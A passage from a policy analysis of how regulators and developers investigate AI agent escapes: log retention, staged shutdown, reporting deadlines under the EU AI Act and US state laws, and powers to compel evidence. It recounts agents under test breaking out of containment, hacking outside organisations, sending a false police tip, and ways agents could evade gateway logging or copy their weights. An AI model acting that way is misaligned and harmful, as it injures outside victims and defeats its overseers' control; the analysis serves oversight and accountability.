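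This fails if an agent finds a way around the gateway or acts through somebody else's account. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four other services. Logging at the model is harder to evade. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, each of the agent's commands begins as model output there, whatever route it takes afterwards. The developer could search those outputs for the victim's name or web address. If an agent copied the weights and ran them elsewhere, this record would stop too.

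A visible label on the agents' traffic would let a victim identify the developer without the developer's help. The label would need a cryptographic signature, because an attacker could forge a plain one to blame someone else. Even a signed label would be missing from traffic that had escaped the gateway, and victims and regulators would still need the developer's own records.

### The legal duties

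Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains the most explicit rule against disturbing the evidence. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under paragraph 6, the provider's investigation must not alter the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes unless the provider has first informed the authorities "of such action". The provider must therefore tell the authorities about the planned alteration as well as the incident.

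The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system but doesn't need their permission, so it could send a message and make the change a minute later. The rule also refers to the period after a report, so it may not cover changes made while the company is still deciding whether to report. Like the rest of Article 73, it doesn't apply in practice before December 2027. Article 55 has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

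The Act's retention periods are similarly uneven:

- Providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Article 19). Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26.
- Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18).
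- A general-purpose developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market (Article 54).
- Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must keep documentation related to a serious incident for at least five years, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes.

The 2026 amendments postponed the six-month minimum for logs, among other duties. No fixed minimum covers the transcripts of a general-purpose model. A developer could delete its transcripts after 30 days, discover an incident on day 40, and then keep its paperwork about the incident for five years without the transcripts. The AI Office could argue that Article 55's duty to "keep track of" serious incidents requires a developer to retain enough to notice them. That reading is reasonable, but a set number of days would be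 much easier for developers to follow.

The American state laws are less specific. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident or what investigation must follow. Ordinary American court rules require a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence. But they don't require it to have recorded anything beforehand, and a company may not reasonably expect a lawsuit after an escape that injured nobody.

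"Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" is the fifth of the ten voluntary practices in the federal guidance. More detailed federal advice may follow, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. GovAI wants reporting laws to specify what data developers must preserve. The table of evidence above could serve as a first draft of that list, but a statute would also need to set a retention period for each item, define when a hold begins, and make deletion during a hold a separate offence.

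### How long is long enough?

Suppose an agent breaks out of a test. A monitoring tool had flagged similar behaviour 45 days earlier, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's discovery in late May and the attack on 11 July. The developer had updated the model 100 days before the breakout. The developer deletes each log a fixed number of days after recording it, and suspends deletion on the day it detects the incident.

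The surviving logs reach back before the breakout by the retention period minus the detection delay. If logs are kept for 90 days and the breakout is detected after 30, investigators have 60 days of history from before it, which includes the earlier warning but not the update.

| Logs kept for | Detected after one week | Detected after one month (30 days) | Detected after three months (90 days) |
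|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 days of history: breakout only | None: logs of the breakout expire that day | Nothing left: logs of the breakout expired 60 days earlier |
| 90 days | 83 days: breakout and warning | 60 days: breakout and warning | None: logs of the breakout expire that day |
| 180 days | 173 days: breakout, warning and update | 150 days: breakout, warning and update | 90 days: breakout and warning |

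If only the logs of the breakout survive, investigators can reconstruct it and identify the outsiders it affected, but they can't check from the logs whether the developer missed an earlier warning. If the logs start after the update, investigators can't compare the agents' behaviour before and after it, so they will struggle to show whether it caused the breakout. If the logs of the breakout are lost, the developer may be unable to work out whom to notify.

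The scenarios in the bottom-left and top-right corners of the table are both realistic. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the false murder tip to 18 July, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. With 30-day logs and no hold, the record would have been deleted before the police knew to ask for it. Anthropic discovered the May visa application only in late September, about four months later, so 90-day logs would also have been deleted by then.

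Even 180 days would have been too short for another of Anthropic's incidents. According to SecurityWeek, the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests but missed a separate batch, which it came across in August while compiling material for METR. In that batch, Anthropic found a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The end of January and the start of August are at least 182 days apart, so a six-month retention minimum would also have expired. Anthropic discovered the incident through these old transcripts and might never have found it if it had deleted them.

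### Stopping the agent without destroying the evidence

It's better to preserve evidence and stop the harm at the same time than to do one after the other. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the federal practices as collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and "then" shutting down the undesired activity. Taken literally, this order would let an agent keep attacking a hospital while engineers studied its logs. The agencies' own overview numbers the two practices but doesn't say "then", and the guidance elsewhere calls for mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" agents.

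Conventional cybersecurity guidance offers some support for waiting before securing affected systems. Security Magazine describes a joint advisory that warns against acting too early, because the intruder may notice and change tactics, and against failing to preserve logs. The argument for waiting is weaker when the intruder is the developer's own AI agent, because the developer can already read the agent's transcripts and has no hidden human attacker to identify, while every extra minute may harm an outsider.

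In most cases the developer can stop the harm and preserve the evidence by shutting the agent down in stages. It can first cut the agent's network access and revoke its credentials, which ends the outside harm but leaves the machine intact. It can then pause the agent and copy the machine's memory and disk before shutting it down. If cutting access fails, the developer should shut the machine down at once, even though this loses whatever was in memory. The model's weights are easier to preserve than aircraft wreckage, because the developer can keep an exact copy and repair the original.

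Article 73(6) fits this approach, since it restricts investigations that alter the system and doesn't mention emergency stops. A new law should expressly allow such stops, because a cautious company might otherwise delay one while its lawyers check whether it is legal. The law should also require developers to record what they changed, when and why.

A hasty repair can also cause problems. After OpenAI's repair in early July, its agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal from August 2026, would devote the first six hours to preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation. This is sensible because people tend to save what fits their theory. For example, a team that blames a network misconfiguration will save the network settings and may let the training records expire.

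### Cost and privacy

Storage costs are a weak reason not to keep transcripts, but a stronger reason not to keep whole test environments. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. At one megabyte each, a generous estimate for text, these would fill 481 terabytes. Storing them would cost roughly $10,000 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Storing 10-gigabyte disk copies of a million test machines would cost about $200,000 a month. A developer could reasonably keep all its transcripts but copy a machine only after an alert.

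Searching the transcripts also takes work, though AI now does much of it. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, about 2% of the total.

Privacy is a better reason for short retention, at least for customers' conversations, which can contain medical details, trade secrets and other people's data. The longer a company keeps them, the more a thief or an overly broad official request can expose. Ezell and colleagues suggest a limited default period that the developer can extend for an investigation. They would allow longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be worse, for example when an agent can spend a user's money, and would strictly limit who qualifies for zero retention. But an extension helps only if someone notices the incident before the default period ends.

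These objections are much weaker for a developer's own tests, which involve few customers' conversations. The false tip, the visa applications and the January break-in all happened in tests, so the longest delays occurred where long retention intrudes least. A law could reasonably require developers to keep test and training transcripts for at least a year and to restrict access to any outsiders' data that the agents picked up. Ordinary customer traffic could stay on a shorter schedule. A year would have covered every delay described here, and even for the January break-in it would have preserved about six months of records from before the incident.

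## Writing the first notice and the later reports

A developer usually has to send its first report before it has finished investigating. The EU's rules allow for this by requiring a series of reports, which starts with a partial account and ends with the cause. American state laws require one short notice. Under both, the deadline runs from the day the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that hasn't noticed an incident has no deadline to meet.

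### The deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice does, though a developer that hasn't signed the Code can follow a different timetable if it can show that the timetable satisfies the Act. Article 73 sets similar limits for high-risk AI systems, but in practice nobody has to meet them before December 2027.

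In an invented case, an agent under test breaks into a delivery company's server on 1 July and copies some files. Nobody at the developer notices until 25 September, when an engineer reading old transcripts finds the break-in. In this case, the event qualifies under every law and nobody is in danger.

| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | Due in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | 30 September, as a cybersecurity breach |
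| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people in several EU countries; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | 10 October |
| California: SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 10 October |
| New York: RAISE Act, and Illinois: SB 315 | 72 hours | 28 September |

The time limits in Article 73 of the EU AI Act are maximums. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police, while the ordinary 15-day report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

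The laws also differ on when the deadline starts to run. Suppose the engineer in the invented case has good evidence on 25 September, but a second team takes until 2 October to confirm it. Illinois counts from the day the developer had facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, which is 25 September. California counts from discovery, and the developer could argue that it discovered nothing until the second team confirmed the evidence. That would move its deadline from 10 to 17 October. The Illinois wording is better because it gives the developer no reason to put off confirming what it already believes.

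The Code counts the reporting deadline from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI had heard of the Hugging Face intrusion by 17 July but linked it to its own agents only on 20 July, so the five days for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July. Article 73 counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. On a literal reading, a provider's 15 days could start when a hospital using its system notices a problem, before the provider knows about it. Article 26 reduces this difficulty by requiring deployers to tell the provider immediately.

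### Occurrence, detection and notice

In the invented case, the developer detects the break-in 86 days after it happens, and those days count toward neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline. If the developer gives notice on 28 September, 89 days after the break-in, it still complies with the strictest state law. A developer that never looks at its old transcripts would not have to report such a break-in.

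In the Australian case, OpenAI took a long time to record the breach and then to report it. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the later events using emails that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The breach therefore went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before giving notice. If the American rules had applied, notice would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour rule and by 27 August under a 15-day rule.

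The email was fairly informative. It described how the model had made the government server carry out instructions without an account or password, and what the model had read there. It reported no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed that the vulnerability existed. By then OpenAI had known about it for at least 34 days.

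The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless blamed OpenAI for taking too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised. Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

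A deadline alone would not have fixed the problem with the inbox. A law should name the office that receives notices and require the developer to keep trying until someone there acknowledges the message. The developer should also have a duty to warn any victim other than the regulator, because the EU and state deadlines cover notice to authorities and do not require anyone to tell the owner of a vulnerable server.

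In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before detection. The Anthropic model sent its false murder tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks of those 81 days, and Anthropic then took one to two weeks to notify the police. That notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline but probably met a 15-day one. Hoefer notes that the police criticised the delays in detection and reporting together, but a stricter notice deadline could have shortened only the reporting delay.

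Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose this publicly, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A developer can meet every EU and state deadline without telling the public anything. An outside laboratory may also notice an escape before the developer does, so the developer's contract with the laboratory should require it to report any suspected escape to the developer the same day.

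Legislators can require developers to search for incidents, though they can't sensibly set a fixed deadline for detection, since a careful search may still miss something. For example, a developer might have to review the transcripts of every hacking test within two weeks of the test, and every monitoring alert within two days. An easier step would be to ask for all three dates on the reporting form. The state forms ask for the date of the incident, and the Code asks for its start and end dates, but neither asks for the date the developer detected it.

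### What the reports must contain

The Code calls for much more information than the state laws do. The Future of Life Institute lists the Code's main items as the timeline, the harm and those affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The developer must supply most of these in the first report and can add the root cause later.

| Content | EU Code of Practice | State laws |
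|---|---|---|
| Date | First report | Yes |
| Why the event legally qualifies | Not listed | Yes |
| What happened | First report, as a chain of events | A short, plain statement |
| Harm and who suffered it | First report | Not listed |
| Which model, and the evidence of its role | First report | Not listed |
| Corrective measures taken or planned | First report | Not listed |
| What the developer thinks authorities should do | First report | Not listed |
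| Root cause | When available, and in the final report | Not listed |
| Related patterns, including near misses | When available, and in the final report | Not listed |

California and Illinois also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But a developer could still complete a state form in a few sentences without naming the model or the victim, or saying what it had done to prevent a repeat. An official would learn from the form that there was something to investigate, but would have to ask for the rest.

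Article 73 does not list what a report must contain, but the European Commission issued a draft template with its draft guidance. The article requires the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action, so a complete report should cover at least these steps.

### Speed against accuracy

Early reports are often wrong about the cause and tend to understate the scale. In its first notice, Hugging Face guessed wrongly about what kind of model had attacked it. OpenAI left four other affected services out of its first notice and called an internal prototype a "pre-release" model. The AI Act may not cover a true prototype, so an official who relied on that notice could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the law applied.

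Errors like these are the best argument for waiting. A victim who receives a mistaken account may fix the wrong flaw, and investigators who spend their first three days drafting have less time to investigate. But a victim can act on some facts long before anyone knows the cause. Services Australia needed to know which server had a flaw and how the agent had exploited it. OpenAI would have needed very strong reasons to leave the agency without that information for a month, and it no longer defends the delay.

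Staged reporting lets the developer send the urgent facts first and correct them later. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. Under the Code, a developer records in its report which items it does not yet have, sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report, so a mistaken first notice may never be corrected.

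In the invented case, suppose the developer files its first notice on 28 September and resolves the incident on 20 November. Its reports might develop like this:

| | First notice, 28 September | Update, by 26 October | Final report, by 19 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 1 July | First attempt on 29 June | 29 June to 1 July |
| Who was affected | One delivery company; search for others continues | Two more companies | Three companies, with the date the developer told each |
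| Cause | Unknown | Suspected gap in the network gateway | Gap in the gateway, and a test that rewarded copied answers |
| Measures | Hacking tests suspended | New gateway under test | New gateway in use, with test results attached |

The first notice should mark each fact as confirmed, suspected or unknown, so that readers know what may change. Each later report should begin with a list of corrections to the earlier ones. Otherwise officials have to compare the reports themselves to find changes, such as a large increase in the number of victims.

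A first notice can be prompt but inadequate. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face incident within about a day of making the connection, but Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The quick notice gave the office an early chance to ask questions, but OpenAI still had to supply the missing information.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a faster sequence. A developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and would then have the power to obtain the information it needed to investigate the cause. The proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the safety case the developer made to the government before release. That definition is very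 broad for a 24-hour deadline, but the deadline is reasonable if the notice needs to include only enough information for officials to decide whether to help contain the damage.

### The White House demand and the federal channel

In its statement of 9 October, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. According to the full text of the statement in Curi and colleagues, companies must remedy all harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat. The task force also told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public immediately and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed.

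The statement doesn't specify whether "immediately" means immediately after an incident or after its detection. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and contacted the government on 8 October. If the duty starts when an incident occurs, no company can comply when detection takes weeks. If it starts at detection, the task force could fairly object to a delay of a week or more, but a company still can't tell whether two days would be acceptable.

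Telling the public immediately can also be dangerous. If a developer announces that a government server has an unrepaired flaw, other people may exploit it. According to Information Age, the Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A better rule would have the developer tell the victim and the authorities first, then the public once the victim has repaired the flaw or a fixed period has passed. The fixed period matters because a victim or a government may prefer that the public never finds out.

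The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes the charter as starting a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. That window closes on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

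Federal guidance published the next day, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), has separate channels through which developers can share control incidents and near misses with three agencies. It lists "Notify Government" ninth of its ten practices, after recovery. This order doesn't mean developers can wait until then, because the guidance calls for consulting the practices continuously throughout an incident.

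Michael's system and the agencies' channels overlap. If an agent hacks a company during a test, the event is both a hack and a control incident, so the agent's developer could reasonably report it to either or both. A single federal form that sent each report to every relevant agency would save work and make reports less likely to go unread at the wrong agency.

### Corrective-action plans and who checks them

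A corrective-action plan sets out what the developer will change to prevent a repeat. "We will strengthen our test environments" is too vague to be useful, because nobody could show that the developer had failed to do it. In the invented case, a useful plan might set a deadline of 12 October for the developer to block all outside traffic except to listed addresses. Engineers who didn't build the new gateway would then try to get around it, and hacking tests would remain suspended until the developer had fixed every route they found.

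In July, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company resumed its cyber tests, which is a good reason to test a repair before resuming. An independent tester trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment might have found the remaining route, but might also have missed it.

Under the federal guidance, developers should verify and strengthen containment before they resume agent activity. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for executives to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been informed of the risks. This makes it harder for a company to treat a restart as a routine engineering decision, but the guidance is voluntary and the executives still work for the developer.

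In the EU, Article 73 requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. The authority may have only an incomplete first report by then, so that report needs to describe the harm well enough to act on. For general-purpose models, the AI Office receives the developer's planned measures in the first report and can follow them through the updates. The Code requires a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved, but it doesn't require a later check that a repair still works.

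The state reporting forms don't call for a plan. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its published commitments. This gives the state some power over a developer, but very little if the developer's commitments are vague.

GovAI recommends that laws require plans for fixing failures, follow-up to make sure developers carry out those plans, and sharing of lessons across the industry. Outside auditors could do some of the follow-up. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors under their nonbinding accord. An auditor can confirm that a gateway blocks what the plan requires. But if the auditor reports only to the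 company that hired it, the regulator still won't know whether the company has fixed the problem, so the law should require the auditor to send its findings directly to the regulator.

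## What regulators can compel: records, explanations, tests and help

A developer decides most of what goes into an incident report. If the report leaves out the transcripts or gives an unconvincing cause, officials need a legal power to obtain more. The EU has the most detailed powers over general-purpose models, but the articles that grant them don't mention explanations. The rules that mention explanations are EU provisions on AI systems and large online platforms, and a 2023 Chinese regulation. American authorities have relied on general investigative and consumer law.

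Regulators can use these powers even if the developer has not reported the incident or the incident is not reportable. An official who learns of an escape from a newspaper can start asking questions before it is settled whether the escape meets the definition of a reportable incident.

### Requests for information about a model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation it must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted and set a deadline. The developer must supply the information requested.

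The documentation should already exist, but additional information does not have to be in any document. The AI Office can ask how many transcripts show an agent contacting an outside company, or why the on-call staff let a test continue, and the developer then has to write an answer. It can presumably also ask what caused an incident, but the developer may not know. A duty to supply information covers what the developer has and what it can find by searching its files, but is hard to read as a duty to spend two weeks on experiments. The AI Office has a better argument against a developer that follows the Code of Practice, because the Code calls for a root cause analysis.

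The words "assessing compliance" also limit the power, since the AI Office must connect each question to an obligation. This is fairly easy, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these developers must address. The AI Office can therefore connect questions about how a developer contains its tests to Article 55, whether or not a particular escape was a serious incident.

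A developer could more plausibly object that the model was still in research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Even if they are right, the AI Office could ask how OpenAI manages the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that model was on the EU market. A complete answer would have to describe the ExploitGym test.

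### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose AI in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as saying the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, gives 1 September, but that is when the Commission discussed the requests with the press.

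Accounts also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were asked about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It reports that the Commission asked certain developers, including some of the most advanced, about security. Mätzler similarly describes extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The figure of 30 therefore probably overstates how many companies had to explain how they contain their models.

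Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about preventing people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These subjects closely follow Article 55, which requires, for example, adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Virkkunen mentioned both the model and the infrastructure.

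#### Whether a "simple" request requires an answer

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In several areas of EU law, this phrase means a request that the recipient may decline, whereas a formal decision obliges it to answer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, uses the phrase in the same sense for requests about AI systems. A simple request must state that "there is no obligation to provide the information requested", though any reply must be correct. If the AI Office asks by decision, it can impose a penalty for each day the company fails to comply, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice.

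Article 91, which covers requests about models, doesn't distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Although its title uses the word "request", the article requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply. Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying, before the powers took effect, that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August.

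The better reading is that the recipients had to answer, because Article 91 doesn't provide for voluntary requests and a heading can't change that. In practice, a developer that didn't reply would probably have received a second request before facing a fine. The Commission could make the duty clear by citing Article 91(5) in the first line of each request and dropping the word "simple".

#### Whether the requests were about the incidents

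Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission took the incidents seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but The Star reports that he gave no details of those discussions. The Commission did not name the recipients. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity risks but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

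Bertuzzi directly linked the requests for information to the break-ins in an October article that Constantin summarises. According to the article, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into outside organisations, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent the requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified this, and Virkkunen named no companies in her speeches that month. But she told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which plainly reflects what happened in the summer.

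The August requests as a whole were therefore general supervision, partly shaped by the incidents. They went to dozens of companies, many with no known incident, and a large share of the questions concerned copyright. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs on 24 August or later. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the requests did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. OpenAI and Anthropic would fit that description, since both had informed the Commission of their break-ins, so a later date is quite possible.

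The Commission may not have opened formal proceedings against the two companies, although Bertuzzi describes it as investigating them. The Star calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission's procedural rules allow it to use its information powers before opening proceedings, so a company can receive a request without being accused of anything.

The finding that voluntary documents were insufficient also matters procedurally. The Commission had no power to compel answers when the incidents occurred in July, so it had to start with what the companies offered. If the formal answers are insufficient too, the AI Office may test the models itself.

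### Testing a model under Article 92

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, after consulting a board of member state representatives, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It need not request information first when investigating a systemic risk. For an evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

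Source code could show investigators how a developer trained a model or connected an agent to its tools. But a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and nobody can read those billions of numbers and see why an agent attacked a company, so investigators have to run the model and observe it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes the power much more specific. The European Commission must adopt a decision that sets out the technical means, components and deadline for access. Access may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch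 off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

With this access, officials or the independent experts they appoint could replay the incident. In the invented case of the delivery company, suppose the developer blames a test that rewarded copied answers. The evaluators could run the same model on a version of the test without that reward and count how often it still tries to break in. If it tries just as often, the reward probably wasn't the immediate cause, though earlier training might have made the behaviour a habit.

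The regulation lists the model and its hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission can request access to, but not the test environment from which an agent escaped. The list is open-ended, so the Commission can also ask for the environment in its decision. It should do so because a replay in a different environment may not reproduce the failure. The evaluators also need the exact version of the model involved in the incident, but Article 92 gives them no remedy if the developer deleted it before the request arrived.

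Article 92 obliges the developer to provide access, but not to have its engineers run experiments or train a second copy of the model with a suspected fault removed. Only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to train that copy, so the AI Office can test whether instructions or tools caused an incident much more easily than whether training did.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement, so slow answers alone are not enough. But a developer about to release a model has a strong commercial reason to resolve the AI Office's concerns quickly.

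### Data, source code and explanations for AI systems

The AI Act gives regulators separate powers over AI systems, the products built on models. Under Article 74(12), providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities "full access" to their documentation and to the datasets they used for training, validation and testing. Access must be relevant to the authority's tasks and limited to what those tasks require.

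Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for access to source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. For example, if a hospital's triage software ranked urgent patients too low, officials would first check the training data for gaps and test the software on sample patients. They could demand the code only if those checks didn't establish whether the software met the requirements.

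These conditions suit ordinary software better than agents. The datasets may well show why triage software underrates one group of patients, but neither they nor the code would record what an agent did during a particular incident. To find that out, the authority would use Article 21, which gives it access to the system's automatically generated logs. The powers over high-risk systems have little practical use before December 2027.

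Article 75a, added by the 2026 amendments, contains the Act's clearest power to demand an explanation from a developer. With exceptions for some sectors, it covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may "order operators to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It may also order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. For models, Articles 91 and 92 don't expressly provide for an order to preserve evidence.

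Article 75a also allows remote and on-site inspections, during which officials can copy records and ask staff for oral or written explanations. An engineer who was on call during an incident may remember doubts that are missing from the company's written answer. But officials can enter premises only in the EU. The staff and records involved in the 2026 escapes were probably mostly in the United States, so remote inspection would be more useful.

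The power to demand explanations is hard to use for an escape. The AI Office holds it to enforce the obligations on AI *systems*, and few of these apply to a system that is not high-risk. The Act bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it has no general rule that such a system must stay inside its test environment. The duties most relevant to containment are in Article 55, which covers *models*, so the AI Office would have to rely on Articles 91 and 92. Legislators could fix this by copying the powers to order explanations and retention into Article 91.

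If a national authority can't complete an investigation of a high-risk system because the developer of the underlying model won't share information, Article 75(3) lets the authority ask the AI Office to obtain it. This helps when the company that sold the product knows little about the model inside it.

### The older EU power over platforms

The wording of Article 75a closely follows the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Article 72 of that law lets the Commission order a very large platform or search engine to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, its databases and algorithms" and to retain documents. During an inspection under Article 69, officials can require the company to explain its organisation, computer systems, algorithms and handling of data, and can record the answers.

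The Commission used these powers in January 2025, when it ordered the social network X to preserve internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms and asked for access to some of its commercial APIs.

The Digital Services Act applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. It could cover an AI assistant that spread dangerous medical advice inside a designated social network, but not an agent that escaped from a private test. A recital in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that authorities may use information from an investigation under either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A platform could therefore explain an algorithm fully to one team at the Commission but refuse to let the AI Office use the answer, so the AI Office would have to ask again under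 its own powers.

### China's duty to explain and assist

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) go furthest on technical assistance. Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with official inspections by explaining, among other things, their algorithm mechanisms and the sources, size, types and tagging rules of their training data. They must also give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". The unofficial English translation quoted here mistranslates the Chinese word for "scale" as "models" and makes algorithm mechanisms sound like a property of the training data.

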